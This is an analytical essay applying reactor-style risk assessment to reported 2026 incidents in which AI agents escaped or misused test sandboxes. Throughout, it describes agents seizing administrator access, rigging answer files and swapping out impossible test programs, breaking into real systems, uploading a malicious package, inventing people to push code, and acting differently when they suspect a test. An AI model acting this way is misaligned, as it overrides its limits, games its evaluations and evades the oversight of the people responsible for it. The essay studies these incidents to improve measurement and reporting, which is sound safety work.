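The new isolation is more thorough than July's. OpenAI describes one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster, so an agent that breaks through one should still be contained by the other. But the repair made on 5 and 6 July also looked adequate when the tests resumed, and agents were online again within two days.

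The agents will change as well. Researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). A forecast that accounts for the repairs but assumes agents no more capable than July's would be too optimistic.

### Working out a range

An estimate of how close the July incident came to catastrophe has to specify which outcome counts as catastrophe, and there is no agreed definition of losing control of an AI system. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios by severity and by how hard they are to stop. The mildest category, "deviation", causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe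 as possible, such as human extinction.

The July incident looks like a deviation on this scale, but other definitions classify cases differently. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, counts a loss of control only when there is no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice includes losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even temporarily. Someone could argue that OpenAI lost control in the European sense for part of July, since it did not know what its agents were doing.

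In this example, the end state is that a group of agents keeps running for at least 30 days after OpenAI starts trying to shut it down. This is far less severe than extinction, but it is specific enough for two analysts to agree on whether it has happened.

The calculation starts on 19 July, when agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The analyst marks everything that had failed by then as failed, including the sandbox, the internet limits and the staff response to earlier warnings, and counts the missing monitors as failed too. The alert and the shutdown that followed both worked, but under the NRC's failure memory approach the analyst still assigns them their normal chances of failing.

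Three barriers then remain:

- security that keeps agents from settling on computers OpenAI does not control, or in a hidden corner of its own
- detection, by OpenAI or by an outside victim
- the shutdown of the agents and their model

Nobody has measured how often any of these fails against such agents, so all the numbers that follow are illustrative. If each barrier fails 1 time in 10 and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, the result is:

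0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011

Shared causes make the total about 11 times as high and account for 93% of it. One possible shared cause is an agent with administrator credentials, which might interfere with alerts, reach more machines and create accounts faster than staff can remove them. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. Staff were another possible shared cause, because a team that misunderstands an alert will probably not order a shutdown.

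The tree also needs a branch for whether the agents try to outlast a shutdown. This is a condition, like the chance that a piece of foam hits the wing, because the agents have to be defeated only if they try. The July agents were mostly trying to pass a test, though keeping their access helped them do that. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have tried anything worse in other circumstances.

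The table gives a range for each input. The last two columns show the chance of reaching the end state when that input is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Result with low value | Result with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agents try to outlast a shutdown | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00011 | 0.0054 |
| Chance that each barrier fails | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.00030 | 0.0050 |
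| Share of failures with a common cause | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.00029 | 0.0030 |
| All three inputs together | | | | 0.000006 | 0.050 |

With every input at its middle value, the result is about 1 in 1,000. Setting all three to their lowest or highest values gives a range from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 20, a nearly 8,000-fold difference. The inputs could easily all be too low or too high together, because each depends on how capable and determined the agents were, which is uncertain. If the inputs were independent, this range would exaggerate the uncertainty.

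An analyst should report the range, because the middle figure only reflects the middle inputs. The table is more useful for showing what to investigate. Under these assumptions, the agents' willingness to resist a shutdown matters most because its plausible range is the widest. Experiments with similar models could narrow that range, but another review of the network logs would not.

Extending the tree to a global catastrophe would mean adding Cotra's later steps, in which the agents recruit newer models, take over a company and gain power over governments. The probability of each step would depend on political and commercial decisions over months or years. Multiplying in several more guesses would lower the estimate and greatly widen its range, without making the July incident easier to judge.

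### Barriers against something that searches

AI agents search for ways past a barrier, unlike a storm that threatens a reactor's diesel generator. This changes what the barrier's failure probability means, because a control that looks almost perfect in a single test can be a poor barrier against a large group of agents. Suppose a control stops 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts to get past it, and 1,200 agents each make ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 70%.

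Once one agent gets past the control, it can tell the others how, and the control may then fail almost every time. Even failed attempts can help the others. On the podcast, Cotra describes agents that rigged their answer files just before submission to send a report to the board when the grader opened them. These agents gained nothing themselves, because their runs ended at that point. The earliest reports showed only that something had read the file, but later ones included part of the command the grader had run. METR concludes that by pooling such results, the group passed milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

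Later agents also used what earlier agents had discovered. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage readable by anyone on the network, and used it to regain administrator access. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra infers from OpenAI's timeline that these agents also read the old message board and finished a project the earlier group had failed to complete, replacing impossible test programs with altered ones. A repair after an incident therefore has to remove what the agents left behind as well as the flaw they used.

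All this makes common-cause failure harder to estimate here than in a reactor. Two generators can both fail because of bad fuel or poor maintenance, and engineers have decades of records on how often that happens. Two software controls can both fail because of a piece of knowledge that did not exist the day before. The 2% to 30% range in the table may therefore be too low for agents that have had days to study a system.

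Agents sometimes obstructed one another too. They overloaded shared tools and ignored requests to pause, and OpenAI found that a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Such obstruction could slow an attack, but nobody designed it as a barrier, and agents with better training in teamwork might do it less. An analyst should therefore give it little credit until someone has measured it.

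### Few failures to learn from

The scarcity of failure data is a more ordinary but still serious problem. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil engineer notes that risk assessors in industry usually have years or decades of records and detailed models of how accidents happen, while AI companies have benchmarks. The engineer thinks superintelligent AI would very probably cause human extinction, but the comparison does not depend on that view.

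Records are also more likely to miss some failures than others. Reliability engineers distinguish an evident failure, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from a hidden one, such as a flat spare. The missing monitors were a hidden failure because the tests ran normally without them, and their absence mattered only when agents began to misbehave. An estimate of p based on the failures that staff happened to notice would be too low.

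The engineer worries that AI training can turn visible failures into hidden ones. If a developer trains a model to pass tests for deception, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to recognise the tests and deceive more skilfully elsewhere. Either outcome lowers the number of recorded failures, but only the first makes the model safer.

### Putting numbers on AI risk anyway

Some researchers have tried to adapt the nuclear industry's methods despite these problems. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept that the usual approach does not work for AI. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. It can also fail in ways that no analyst had listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task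 to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

They respond by making the estimates coarser and the reasoning more explicit. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace paths from these to harm in society, and place each risk in bands of likelihood and severity that are typically a factor of ten wide. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice so that others can challenge them.

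Airlines use coarse grades for much the same reason, and bands suit the evidence better than a figure with two decimal places. But bands do not remove the uncertainty. If three probabilities each lie in a band that spans a factor of ten, their product can lie anywhere in a range that spans a factor of 1,000. The written assumptions are probably the more valuable part of the method, because they show which disagreement produces the range.

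Another approach uses a bow-tie diagram, which has the loss of control in the middle, threats on the left and consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are supposed to prevent the loss of control, and barriers on the right to limit the damage. A bow-tie model published in June 2026 has six threats and six consequences, and takes all its probabilities from surveys and other published opinion. Based on 1,000 random draws from these inputs, the estimated chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 is 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

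That range is far too narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so a pessimistic value for one threat tends to cancel an optimistic value for another. But someone who misjudges how hard AI is to control will probably misjudge several threats and barriers in the same direction. In the model's own sensitivity test, setting the starting probabilities of all six threats to their low values together gave a result of 8.2%, and setting them to their high values gave 17.9%, both well outside the supposed 90% range. The result's reported agreement with expert estimates is weak support because the inputs also came from experts.

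The model also mixes likelihood with severity. It gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, which its creators present as the severity once control has been lost, but the calculation has already multiplied each consequence by the chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance, 12.8%, gives about 14, which exceeds the scale because the model adds up six consequences that could occur together. A reader could wrongly conclude from the 1.85 that losing control of advanced AI would be fairly mild, when the figure is low largely because the model uses a low probability of that happening.

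### The objection to chains of events

A deeper criticism of event trees and bow-ties is that they model an accident as a chain of barrier failures, when an accident can also happen because parts that each work as intended interact badly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety-engineering method that treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst names the losses to avoid, then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst then looks for commands that would be unsafe and the reasons a controller might give them.

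Much of the July incident fits this description. The agents were persistent because OpenAI had trained them to be. The package server let agents see one another's activity because it was never built to keep users apart. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters. An event tree that starts when an agent leaves its sandbox would leave out all of these choices. But the objection covers only part of the incident, because the server and Hugging Face's systems also had security flaws, and barriers that should have stopped the agents failed.

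Wisakanto and colleagues already accept that counting component failures is not enough, and their method includes feedback between AI systems and society. They argue for keeping probabilities because decision-makers need to compare risks, including rare ones with no historical record. A diagram of controls can show that a path to disaster exists, but a company cannot decide from the diagram alone whether to spend its next month on that path or another.

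The control-based method has also not yet been extended to the situation that arose in July. Barrett and colleagues studied a simple system with one controller, and they say they have not fully addressed cases such as systems with several AI agents or AI that modifies its own training. They leave open whether the method would work for AI much more capable than today's.

The two camps are closer than their argument makes them seem. Barrett and colleagues thank Wisakanto and Rogero for comments on their draft, and the two methods can be used in sequence, with the control diagram finding paths that the event tree then tries to quantify. In July, for example, the leaders handling the intrusion did not hear what some OpenAI staff had learned about the message board. An event tree would normally assign each warning a separate probability of being ignored. A control diagram would show that there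 was no reliable feedback from the people who saw the warnings to the people who could act on them. The analyst could then enter that gap in the tree as a shared cause of all the missed warnings.

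## What AI test results and incident counts measure

The probabilities in the Hugging Face estimate were guesses, and published data can replace only a few of them. Anthropic reports how often its Claude models try to leave a sandbox in tests, and companies and journalists have counted incidents. Most of the test results concern λ, very little published evidence concerns p, and the largest incident count measures neither.

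### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents ranged from bypassing guardrails and creating message boards to escaping sandboxes and hijacking websites. Some happened in real use and others in tests, including tests that deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. The total includes successful and unsuccessful attempts.

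An analyst can't get λ from this total without knowing how many runs produced it. Mills's sources said only that companies conduct "hundreds of thousands of test runs" or more. If the total were 30,000, there would be one incident in every 10 runs with 300,000 runs, and one in every 1,000 with 30 million. Neither rate would be right for tests, because some of the incidents came from real use.

To calculate p, the probability that an attempt gets past every barrier, the analyst needs to know how many attempts the barriers stopped. If 100 of the 30,000 attempts got past every barrier, p would be 1 in 300, and if 10,000 did, it would be 1 in 3. The total also depends on the unit of counting, because the agents that used the message board before the Hugging Face attack could add either 1 or 1,200 to it.

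The Axios report is good evidence that the companies know of far more misbehaviour than they have made public. It cannot show whether their models misbehave often or their barriers are weak.

### Rates with a denominator

Mills also cites a more useful figure from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping, so the figure is an estimate of λ per run for agents given tasks that are impossible inside the sandbox.

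Anthropic has a larger test of the same kind, called Siren. It gives a model a routine task in a sandbox that Anthropic has deliberately weakened, and places something helpful outside (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. The helpful item might be a file, a login credential or a simulated internet service. The task may be urgent or require a search, but it never tells the model to leave the sandbox or permits it to use what is outside. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the whole test.

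Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using something found there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Yang reports that the newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 family, reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but made unauthorised use of what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%. The older Mythos 5 had an unauthorised use rate of 25.8%.

Either rate could serve as λ, as long as p is measured from the same starting event. If that event is the model reaching outside, the model's decision not to use what it finds counts as a barrier.

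A model's rates also depend heavily on the test. As a member of the Claude 5.5 family, Opus 5.5 reached outside the sandbox in at least 21% of Siren's scenarios, where leaving helped but wasn't necessary. It tried to escape in only 1.5% of the runs where leaving was the only way to finish. The two tests probably differ in how easy the holes were to find and in what counted as an attempt.

### What a weakened sandbox leaves out

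Testers who build a hole into a sandbox are assuming a failure, as analysts do when they mark a generator "failed" in a reactor model. The test measures how often an agent uses the hole. It gives little evidence of how often a sandbox meant to be secure has a hole, or how often an agent can make one.

A newer model can therefore do better on the test and still escape more often. Suppose an older model tries to escape in 25% of runs and succeeds in 1 attempt in 1,000, while a newer, more skilled model tries in 2% of runs and succeeds in 1 attempt in 20. The older model escapes in 1 run in 4,000 and the newer one in 1 run in 1,000. Testing in a weakened sandbox would show that attempts fell about twelvefold, but not that escapes rose fourfold.

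Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides some evidence about stronger sandboxes. The company searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its standard sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited several configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. To turn this into a failure probability, an analyst would need to know how many attempts the sandboxes withstood.

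Siren also measures the effect of safeguards, which do not all act on the same quantity. Yang reports that telling a model what its sandbox is, what it may access and when to stop reduced attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%, which lowers λ. Anthropic's "auto mode" is a barrier that checks each action before it runs, so it lowers p. With both safeguards and a tool for reporting sandbox flaws in place, unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

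A result of 0% does not rule out a sizeable risk. If a model faced 1,700 independent scenarios once each and never misbehaved, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as about 1 in 570, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar situations would produce about 1,800 cases of unauthorised use.

### Models that suspect a test

A test rate applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an experiment in which an agent inferred that it was in a sandboxed evaluation from its surroundings and what it knew about the institute's work. AISI warns that such an agent may no longer behave as it would in ordinary use.

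A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make its measured rate of misbehavior much lower than its rate in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and never tries to escape in those runs, but tries to escape in 15% of the runs where it suspects nothing. Its measured rate is 0.1 × 15%, or 1.5%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real runs, its rate there is 0.9 × 15%, or 13.5%, nine times as high.

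A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may think its actions have no real consequences. After several Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic built a simulated version of the most worrying case. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so their rate on a real network might be much lower.

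But a model's statement that it is in a simulation does not reliably show how it would act if it believed the situation was real. When Anthropic edited the record of the real incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An analyst therefore cannot simply discard every run in which a model mentions a test, or assume that the remaining runs give the true rate.

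### The escapes disclosed in summer 2026

Anthropic found those break-ins by searching its old test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. In each, a Claude model was supposed to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network and broke into a real organisation's systems instead. The company found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

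Network isolation was the barrier that failed in all four incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open. In reactor terms, this was a degraded condition. The incidents are evidence that a sandbox may be open when its operators believe it is sealed, but not of how well a sealed sandbox resists attack, since the models did not have to defeat the barrier. An estimate of how often sandboxes are left open should divide by the number of test environments checked, not the number of runs.

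Later barriers did little. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after it identified the target as real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so its restraint was much less reliable than the single observed outcome suggested. Rerunning an event in this way comes close to measuring what a CCDP estimates. AI near-misses should be easier to study than reactor near-misses in this respect, because reactor analysts cannot rerun a storm.

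Anthropic also tested newer monitors on the incidents, which gives some rare evidence about p. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. A different set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. This was a common-cause failure, because the model's bad argument that it was in a simulation caused both its own restraint and the monitors to fail. Three incidents are far too few for a failure rate, and Anthropic already knew what had happened in each.

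The AISI incident had a different cause. The institute ran a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents built on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and says that this was not a sandbox escape. No network barrier existed to stop the agents attacking outside systems, so none failed. AISI also did not monitor the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI shut everything down within an hour of the alert. The worst attempt failed because a human maintainer of the software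 project refused the code. AISI had no control over that barrier, and it describes the margin in several cases as narrow. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that detection after the fact will not be enough.

Unlike the Axios total, the counts for this incident come with the number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. But the nine runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The 21% applies to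 a hard and sometimes faulty test with open internet access, and one persistent agent took most of the actions.

### How searching old logs raises the count

The number of incidents on record depends on how thoroughly people look:

expected recorded events = λ × exposure × chance of detection

Anthropic's count of such incidents rose from zero in early July to three at the end of the month and four in August. The fourth incident took place in January and the earliest of the others in April, so charting them by date of discovery would misleadingly suggest a sudden outbreak. The searches raised the chance of detecting incidents in runs that were already over, so they could not have changed λ.

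Closer routine monitoring also raises incident counts. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its transcripts after tests had run. If a company goes from reviewing 5% of transcripts to reviewing all of them, its count will rise about twentyfold even if its models behave as before. Anthropic has since added a system that blocks escape attempts in real time and alerts a person. This should prevent accidents but also add many blocked attempts to the record.

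A wider search can also make a rate look much lower. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, found no further incidents as severe, and ended with seven affected runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because the wider search added so many transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Even the 141,006 figure is a doubtful denominator, because it counts runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and nobody has said in how many it actually did.

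The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but even a search that catches 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time.

To tell whether λ is rising, an analyst needs to date each event by when it happened and search every period in the same way. Even without these steps, a higher count can show that λ was higher all along than people had thought. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. That was a reasonable response to learning of old events.

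### From a test rate to a forecast

How much a failure in a test should change anyone's view of the risk in real use depends partly on whether a similar situation could arise there, as Anthropic notes in a post on its auditing methods. The calculation is:

expected initiating events = N × [s × t + (1 − s) × u]

Here N is the number of real runs, s is the share of them in which the tested situation arises, t is the rate measured in the test, and u is the rate in all other runs.

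Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million runs a month. In tests, they try to leave the sandbox in 1.5% of runs with an impossible task, the same rate as Opus 5.5. They try in one in a million of all other runs. The table shows how the forecast changes with the share of real tasks that are impossible.

| Share of real tasks that are impossible | Attempts from impossible tasks | Attempts from all other runs | Total a month |
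|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 10 | 1,510 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 10 | About 10 |

Applying the 1.5% directly to all 10 million runs would give 150,000 attempts, a hundred times more than even the top row. In the bottom row the test result hardly matters, because nearly all the attempts come from situations the test did not cover.

A company could estimate s by sampling its real tasks and checking how many of them an agent could complete with the access it had. At least in training, faulty tasks are not rare. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

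The rate u is harder to estimate because it covers situations that nobody thought to test. Anthropic acknowledges that before the summer its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's tests now include impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. These additions leave fewer situations untested, but the next incident may come from one of those that remain.

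The number of escapes also depends on p, the probability that the sandbox fails during an attempt. In the middle row, 25 attempts a month would lead to about one escape every three years if the sandbox failed 1 time in 1,000, and to two or three a month if it failed 1 time in 10. The company cannot determine which of these to expect from any of the test rates above.

### What reporting rules record

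Existing rules mostly focus on whether an event was serious enough to report. The OECD's definitions divide events into those that led to harm and those that plausibly could have. They do not require anyone to state the exposure or which barriers the event challenged. An attempt that a sandbox stopped and one that failed by luck can both count as "AI hazards".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer could mention barriers in the description, but the law does not require this or the number of runs.

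The threshold also excludes most near-misses. Under SB 53, a loss of control qualifies if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can qualify without causing injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four incidents probably would not have qualified, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the company found no attempt to evade its oversight.

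New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 required reports to include the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short description, so it had the same gaps.

Escalation rules specify when staff must step in. Anthropic has asked its outside testers to run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the test as soon as a model goes beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot quickly show that a severe alert is false. These rules should make tests safer, and the alerts would help estimate λ if companies also recorded the number of runs. But a run that ends at the first violation doesn't test the later barriers, so companies will need separate tests to learn how reliable those are.

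The framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* comes closer to what an analyst needs. It calls for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Its purpose is to find the causes of an incident. An analyst who also wants to estimate λ and p would need a report with these fields:

- the end state, and the action that counts as the start of the event
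- the model version, its instructions, and the safeguards that were switched on
- the number and length of comparable runs, including those in which nothing happened
- how many runs presented the same opportunity, such as an open connection or an impossible task
- the number of initiating events, including those that the first barrier stopped, and any links between the agents
- what happened at each barrier: whether it held, failed or was missing, or the event never reached it
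- why the event stopped, with luck and the model's own decision listed separately from barriers
- when the event began, when someone noticed it and when it ended
- how people found it, and which other logs they searched in the same way

A developer could not gather all of this in 72 hours. It could report the event and the state of the barriers immediately, then publish the numbers of runs and blocked attempts every quarter.
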